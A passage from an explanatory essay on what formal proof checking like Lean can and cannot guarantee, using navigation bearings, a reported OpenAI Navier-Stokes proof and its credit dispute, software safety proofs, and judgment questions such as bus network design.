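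A bearing, however, gives the crew information about the ship's surroundings, while Lean checks a proof only against a statement and definitions that someone has written. Proving the wrong statement is like taking a careful bearing on the wrong tower. On a chart, the other two bearings would often reveal the mistake, but a formal proof has no such cross-check unless someone adds one. A mathematician can read the statement closely, test the definitions on familiar cases, or ask a colleague to write the statement separately and compare the two. These checks need people who know the subject and pay attention, and they can be neglected, as when the officers of the Royal Majesty didn't use the independent evidence they had of their position.

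Lean's rejection of a proof is also harder to interpret than a poor position fix. If three bearings don't meet at a point, at least one of them is off. Lean may reject a proof because the theorem is false, but also because the proof omits a step that any mathematician could supply.

The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run the Lean code instead of taking OpenAI's word for the mathematics. But running the code can't show who deserves credit for an idea. According to Willison (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had worked on related problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and had put their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release, but it can't rule out that de-identified data from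 the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Answering Buckmaster's question would require records of the training data, which a proof doesn't contain.

### Guarantees for software

Proof checkers can also test claims about programs. Someone states exactly what a program must never do, such as crash with a memory error, and a person or model then tries to prove from the code that it never does.

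Such a guarantee holds only within the limits stated in the theorem. Suppose a model proves that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, as long as it runs as a single thread. The proof covers every input within those limits, which ordinary testing can rarely do. But it doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that run several threads, and it doesn't show that the program's answers are correct.

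Someone also has to decide what the program should do. The design of the John S. McCain's steering system let one station take the steering on its own, so a proof that the system moved control exactly as specified would not have prevented the collision. A much more useful proof would have shown that control could never move without both stations' consent, but someone would have had to think of that requirement first.

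### Questions with no comparable check

For many questions, the available checks are weaker or slower than machine proof checking. Tests can show that a program gives the right output in some cases, but not that it does so in all cases. A forecast can't be checked until the outcome is known, often long after someone had to act on it. In medicine or engineering, an experiment can test a prediction, but it takes time and may harm people if the prediction is wrong.

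Questions of judgment may have no such check. No program can determine whether a contract is fair, which risks are worth taking, or whether a summary leaves out what matters most to its reader. Christiano offered HCH as a definition of a person's enlightened judgment, so it was meant to cover these questions too.

A program can sometimes check part of the answer to such a question. Suppose a city asks a team of models to design its bus network. A program could confirm that the plan stays within budget and puts a stop within 400 metres of every home, but not that people will take the bus or that the city was right to choose 400 metres.
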